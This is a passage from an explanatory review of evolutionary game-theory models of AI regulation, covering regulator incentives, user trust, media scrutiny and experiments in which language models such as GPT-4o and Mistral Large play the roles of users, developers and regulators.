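Three of the same researchers, without Ogbo, had already found that rewards for catching violators can be self-defeating. Their paper, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), studies a proposal for regulatory markets, in which AI companies must buy oversight from competing private regulators that work to government targets.

In the model, private regulators choose whether to pay an extra cost of 1 for good evaluation tools and staff. Companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be, and some act safely only if the regulator is good. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a good regulator earns nothing from these companies because they act safely, so it loses 1. A poor regulator catches nobody and breaks even. In the simulations, regulators stop investing and companies behave as if there were no regulators.

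Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator an amount g and taking it back from those that miss unsafe behaviour. With companies that respond to oversight, a good regulator keeps g − 1, while a poor one is left with nothing. Good regulation therefore pays when g is more than 1. The simulations use g = 1.2, the race example's risk of disaster (0.6) and speed advantage (1.5), and regulators that detect 60% of unsafe companies. Most of the unsafe behaviour then disappears, but some returns whenever companies have been safe for so long that poor regulators keep their payments too.

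These "vigilant incentives" and conditional trust both work because they give a regulator something to lose when every company is behaving well, which a bounty does not. Vigilant incentives depend less on the public, but the government has to be able to discover what its regulators missed. A government with that ability could also regulate directly. In the model, direct regulation removes unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone, but it also slows companies in the innovation zone. Bova and colleagues prefer the market for this reason. In their main results, they measure welfare only by the companies' payoffs.

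### Where a regulator's money comes from

Under conditional trust, full compliance depends on regulators losing money when users stop using AI. A public agency with a fixed budget loses nothing, so the formula for rewards again gives its gain from enforcing, and compliance is again only partial. In the example, full compliance requires at least a third of the regulator's funding to depend on adoption.

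This kind of funding also gives regulators a reason to appear honest without enforcing the rules. If a lax regulator could buy a good reputation for 0.5, it would keep 2.5 of its funding, while an honest one keeps 2 after paying for enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues suggest studying a rule that makes AI companies pay for evaluations the government considers essential. These fees could cover the cost of enforcement, but a lax regulator might collect them too unless someone checked its work.

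The copying process needs many regulators, but most countries have only a few bodies that could regulate advanced AI. This matters most for the basic model's pessimistic result, in which each of 100 regulators cuts corners because its own behaviour hardly affects how far users trust AI. A single national regulator could foresee that lax enforcement would eventually drive users away and that it would lose its funding, so it might enforce the rules without any reward. The model better fits private auditors or countries that watch one another. Alalawi and colleagues propose a future version with competing regulatory blocs, in which developers can move to friendlier jurisdictions and regulators copy more successful blocs.

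### What users can see

Conditional users in the model know each regulator's reputation before they decide, at no cost and without error. *Trust AI Regulation?* does not specify how they would learn it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) points out this gap and adds the media as a fourth population. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) keeps the original three roles and has language models play them.

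Users can't always find out what a regulator is supposed to do. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. The non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to enforce its request for information, according to its own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

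When testing is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is careful or careless. In the model, regulators would then have nothing to gain from a reputation for enforcement. To make testing more open, Alalawi and colleagues recommend a register of AI models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system. They also suggest that regulators publish their tests in advance and later explain how they dealt with unexpected findings.

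Regulators can gain from enforcing even when users' information is imperfect. Suppose users always recognise a good regulator but mistake a lax one for a good one with probability m. At full compliance, a regulator then gains b_R(1 − m) − c_R by enforcing, which in the example is positive if m is below two-thirds. If only half of the funding depended on adoption, m would have to be below one-third.

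How users judge a regulator's reputation also matters. Bova and colleagues warn that a rating system can become a hidden bounty if it favours regulators that report many violations. A regulator whose companies all behave well would have nothing to report, so it would lose its good reputation.

More seriously, the model lets users choose only between conditional trust and rejecting AI. It leaves out people who adopt AI whatever the regulator does. If unsafe AI is still useful to them, these people do better than conditional users whenever regulators are lax. If unsafe AI harms them, they do as well as conditional users once all regulators enforce, and better if checking a regulator's reputation takes any effort. They could therefore spread in a safe market and remove the pressure that made it safe. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they gave each kind of player only a few strategies.

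*Trust or Check?*, on which Ogbo is one of six equal first authors, includes careless users and makes checking costly. In its main example, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and adoption earns the developer 4 a round. Safety costs 0.5 a round, while the fine for unsafe work is only 0.1, so with users who never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. Users who check every round leave after the first unsafe one, so an unsafe developer averages only 0.39 a round over the ten.

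When checking costs little, developers in this model become safe even though the fine is smaller than the cost of safety. When a check costs 0.5, an eighth of what safe AI is worth to the user, careless adoption spreads and safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, users end up rejecting AI and developers stay unsafe. These results support the emphasis on discerning users. However, users in the model check developers directly and regulators appear only as a fixed fine, so the results don't show whether the public could judge a regulator's work.

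### Harm to people who don't use the system

*Trust AI Regulation?* assumes that anyone who rejects an AI system is safe from it. This assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot better than a system that helps criminals attack a power grid. Suppose safe AI is worth 4 to a user and r is 0.5, so an unsafe system is still worth 2. If each use of the unsafe system also does 3 units of harm to other people, society loses 1 overall, but the user still benefits. Better information about regulators wouldn't change the user's incentive, because the harm falls on other people.

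*Both Eyes Open* comes closer to dealing with this problem by adding harm to outsiders. When that harm is worth about 20% of the benefit of having new AI sooner, over-regulation stops being an important concern, and larger payments to regulators become worthwhile. The companies still ignore the harm, so their behaviour does not change. Bova and colleagues conclude that voluntary safety agreements cannot replace government targets in such cases.

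## Media scrutiny and tests with language-model agents

Journalists can act as soft regulators by warning a developer's users, because the developer loses money if those users leave, even though journalists can't fine it or ban its product. Ogbo is one of 18 authors on each of two papers that model this effect. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, leave out regulators and ask whether reporting alone can make AI safer. *Media and responsible AI governance*, published online in April 2026 in the Royal Society journal *Philosophical Transactions A*, adds the media to the earlier game between users, developers and regulators.

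### Users who pay for reliable reporting

In the first model, a developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its system, and making the system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.1. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two media sources. The good source investigates and is right 90% of the time, but following it reduces the user's payoff by 0.1. The bad source is no more accurate than a coin toss, but following it doesn't reduce the user's payoff. Both sources are always available and never change their behaviour.

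| User's policy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Always adopts | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Follows bad media | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Follows good media | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A developer gains from being safe only when it meets a user who follows good media, so being safe is the better choice if more than 31% of users do so. For users, following good media is the best choice when between 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Below that range they do better by refusing AI, and above it they do better by always adopting it, which saves the 0.1 they give up by following good media.

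This produces cycles. Good reporting makes developers safer, so users stop paying for it. Unsafe developers then take advantage of the uncritical users, and good reporting becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find these cycles in both replicator dynamics and simulations of 100 users and 50 developers.

The population can also collapse into a state where every developer is unsafe and no user adopts. In one example, where safety costs 0.2, a population that starts with 50% safe developers keeps cycling, while one that starts with 45% collapses. Of roughly 1.17 million starting points tested with the replicator equations, 38.6% led to collapse. Cooperation averaged 0.54 across all of them, on a scale where 1 means every developer is safe and every user adopts. Results from the finite simulations are more hopeful, because random changes of strategy let the population escape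 from collapse.

Inaccurate or expensive reporting removes developers' incentive to be safe. With the payoffs above, good media is worth paying for only if its reports are correct more than about 69% of the time. If its price doubles to 0.2, that threshold rises to about 88%. Below 62.5% accuracy, developers gain nothing from safety even if every user follows the good source.

The paper reports that cooperation can survive until the cost of good media reaches about 0.35 or the cost of safety reaches about 0.25. The first limit is hard to reconcile with the payoffs in the table, because at 90% accuracy, a user always does better by simply adopting or refusing once good media costs more than 0.21.

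The paper's real examples involve more than users' choices. Google improved its AI search feature after a social media post about it suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient drew press coverage. This case is close to the model. But when Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses, although the story wasn't about the safety of its products. The model leaves out embarrassment, staff pressure and fear of legislation, which may matter as much as lost customers.

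### Media with a reputation to protect

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, journalists and other commentators form a population of their own and copy whichever approach pays better. A commentator can investigate at a cost c_I and always get the right answer, or guess and be wrong with probability p_w. When users follow its recommendations, a right one earns it b_I in reputation and a wrong one costs it c_w. If y is the share of users who follow recommendations, investigating pays when

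c_I < y·p_w(b_I + c_w).

If all users follow recommendations, guesses are wrong half the time, b_I is 5 and c_w is 1, a commentator that guesses expects to earn 2. One that investigates earns 4.5 if an investigation costs 0.5, but nothing if it costs 5. Investigating earns more than guessing only if it costs less than 3, and this threshold falls to 0.3 if only 10% of users follow recommendations. When unsafe AI harms users, a population in which no users follow recommendations and no commentators investigate can therefore stay that way.

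The formula also assumes that the public eventually learns which recommendations were right. If nobody noticed the wrong ones, guessing would earn the same reputation as investigating and cost nothing.

The need for formal regulation depends on what the commentators investigate. In one version of the model, they investigate developers. With the paper's values, a safe developer then earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, because informed users reject its product. Safe development is stable without enforcement, so regulators stop enforcing. The preprint's stability table supports this outcome, but the accompanying list of stable outcomes omits it. If commentators only guess and regulators are lax, an unsafe developer earns 2 and a safe one 1.5, so unsafe development spreads.

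In the other version, commentators investigate regulators, which gives users the information they need for conditional trust. This reporting supports formal regulation, but as in the earlier game, full compliance can't last if enforcement costs more than the regulator's funding.

These results suggest that investigating developers is a better use of journalists' time than investigating regulators, because it works however much enforcement costs. But in the model, both kinds of investigation have the same cost and perfect accuracy. Judging whether an AI system is safe may require technical staff and access that a newspaper doesn't have, while a regulator's record, if public, may be easier to check.

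Like the earlier trust model, this one leaves out users who adopt everything. Those users drive the cycles in the first media model, so the stable safe outcome here may depend on their absence.

Neither paper makes a strong case for replacing government with the press. In their abstract, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues describe the media as guiding safety "even in the absence of formal government oversight", but in their discussion they write that enforcement, mainly by governments, is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances. They acknowledge that their model covers only harm to users, not copyright violations, biased decisions about other people or political polarisation. The model also leaves out media bias and users who hear conflicting reports from several sources.

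### Language models as players

In two papers Ogbo co-wrote, language models also play the regulation games. The experiments use software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues developed without her and presented in *FAIRGAME* (2025). The software combines a file of payoffs and settings with a written template, sends the resulting prompt to a language model for each player, and records the choices.

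Both papers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The same model filled every role in a game, and the players could not communicate. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* has a user, a developer and a regulator, who play either once or for ten rounds. The media paper adds a commentator and uses only single-round games.

The prompt in the media paper describes the four roles, assigns one to the model, and lists the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. It instructs the model to maximise its rewards and reply only with "Option A" or "Option B". These neutral labels are meant to stop words such as "trust" from influencing the answer.

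The prompt in the published example also never explains its labels. Option A means enforcing the rules, developing safely or adopting AI, depending on the role, and a model has to infer this from the payoffs. The introduction describes the choices in the opposite order, with lax regulation, fast development and rejection first, so a model that matched the labels to that order would get them backwards.

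Neither paper's main text gives the number of runs for each setting. The tests in the *FAIRGAME* paper repeated every game ten times, but that number may not apply here. The ten rounds of a repeated game are not independent runs, because each choice can depend on earlier ones.

### Trust and enforcement in the experiments

The three-player experiments use the payoffs from the earlier simulations, with a risk factor r of 0.2 when unsafe AI is still somewhat useful and −0.1 when it is harmful. The table compares the main pattern in single-round games with the evolutionary predictions.

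| Users' trust | Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0.5 | Unsafe or partly safe AI adopted if useful; no adoption if harmful | Mostly no adoption; some full compliance if unsafe AI is useful | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Unconditional | 5 | Mostly unsafe AI adopted if useful; no adoption if harmful | Mostly no adoption | Adoption, safe development and enforcement |
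| Conditional | 0.5 | Adoption, safe development and enforcement | Mostly as predicted | No adoption, unsafe development and lax regulation |
| Conditional | 5 | Little or no adoption | More trust and compliance than predicted | No adoption, unsafe development and lax regulation |

Under conditional trust, GPT-4o matches the theory when the cost of enforcement is low, and Mistral Large matches it when the cost is high. Mistral Large behaves the same way at both costs, so its one match may be a coincidence. Its cooperation under unconditional trust is even harder to explain by payoffs, because when enforcement costs 5 and everyone else cooperates, a regulator gets −1 if it enforces and 4 if it does not.

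Repeated play changed the results. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated often at first and less later, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped in the early rounds and then recovered. According to the paper, repetition usually encourages cooperation in such games because players can respond to one another's behaviour, but only Mistral Large's recovery fits that expectation.

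The personality tests covered single-round games with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and harmful unsafe AI. One player at a time received a personality: a risk-averse or risk-taking user, an aggressive or cooperative developer, or a lenient or strict regulator. Although GPT-4o was more trusting than Mistral Large, the main outcome in most cases was no adoption, unsafe development and lax regulation. This is surprising because the personality descriptions nearly dictate the player's choice. For example, a strict regulator was told to require verification before deployment.

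The abstract of *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* warns that conditional trust "may deteriorate the 'social pact'". In single-round games without personalities, this happened with Mistral Large but not with GPT-4o, which became more trusting. The warning is therefore weak evidence against the earlier finding that discerning users improve regulation.

The four-player games follow the theory more closely in some respects. Commentators investigated when accurate reporting brought a large enough reputational benefit. When it brought none, a larger penalty for being wrong made them investigate more. Developers were usually safe when commentators investigated them, and regulators did not enforce. When commentators investigated regulators instead, developers were less safe and, contrary to the prediction, regulators still mostly failed to enforce.

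Some of this agreement requires little strategic reasoning. In the published example prompt, lax regulation gives the regulator a higher payoff in all eight combinations of the other players' choices. A model can therefore find the predicted answer by comparing pairs of payoffs, without anticipating what the other players will do.

### What the experiments can show

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* uses language models because they can add personalities and memory to an otherwise very simple game. The game is also unusual, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers from textbooks. And if governments or companies start using AI agents to help draft rules, they will need to know how those agents handle such choices.

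The last argument is the most convincing, because the AI system's behaviour is then the subject of study. A useful test would need the model, instructions and information that the organisation planned to use.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about people, because neither paper compares the models' choices with those of real regulators, developers or readers. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* suggests that GPT-4o's mixed results reflect real attitudes to AI in its training data, but calls its interpretations hypotheses that need testing. It also warns that switching language models can change the results as much as switching to a different sample of people.

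The experiments also do not test the evolutionary process itself. A language model in a single-round game does not copy other players, and in a repeated game it receives only the history of its own small group. Random variation in its answers is not a substitute for selection. If its choices match the long-run prediction, this might be because the payoffs make one option obvious or because the prompt happens to favour it.

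Newer models have replaced both of those tested, and searches found no rerun of either regulation game with them. Related experiments give reasons to expect different results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which Ogbo did not co-author, tested five newer models in 10,000 ten-round games of a two-player cooperation dilemma. The study multiplied every payoff by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the units but not which choice is better. Cooperation nevertheless ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20 and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

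Under the evolutionary copying rule, scaling up the payoffs has the same effect as raising the selection intensity, β, which should produce more defection in this dilemma. Taken together, the five models instead cooperated more at larger scales.

Personality instructions were unreliable too. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative. At larger payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed this and behaved as expected, but Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 did not. The regulation experiments used only one scale of payoffs, so a change of units might have changed their results too.

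*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models in a repeated dilemma, whereas GPT-4o had ranked last of three in an earlier study. The paper suggests that a model's generation affects how cooperative it is, but the earlier study used a different game, which may also have contributed to the change in ranking.

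*Trust or Check?* studies learning with reinforcement-learning agents instead of language models. These agents adjust their choices by trial and error, using only their own payoffs. They aren't necessarily realistic models of people either, but their learning rule is known, so researchers can trace a change in behaviour to the payoffs rather than to the wording of a prompt.
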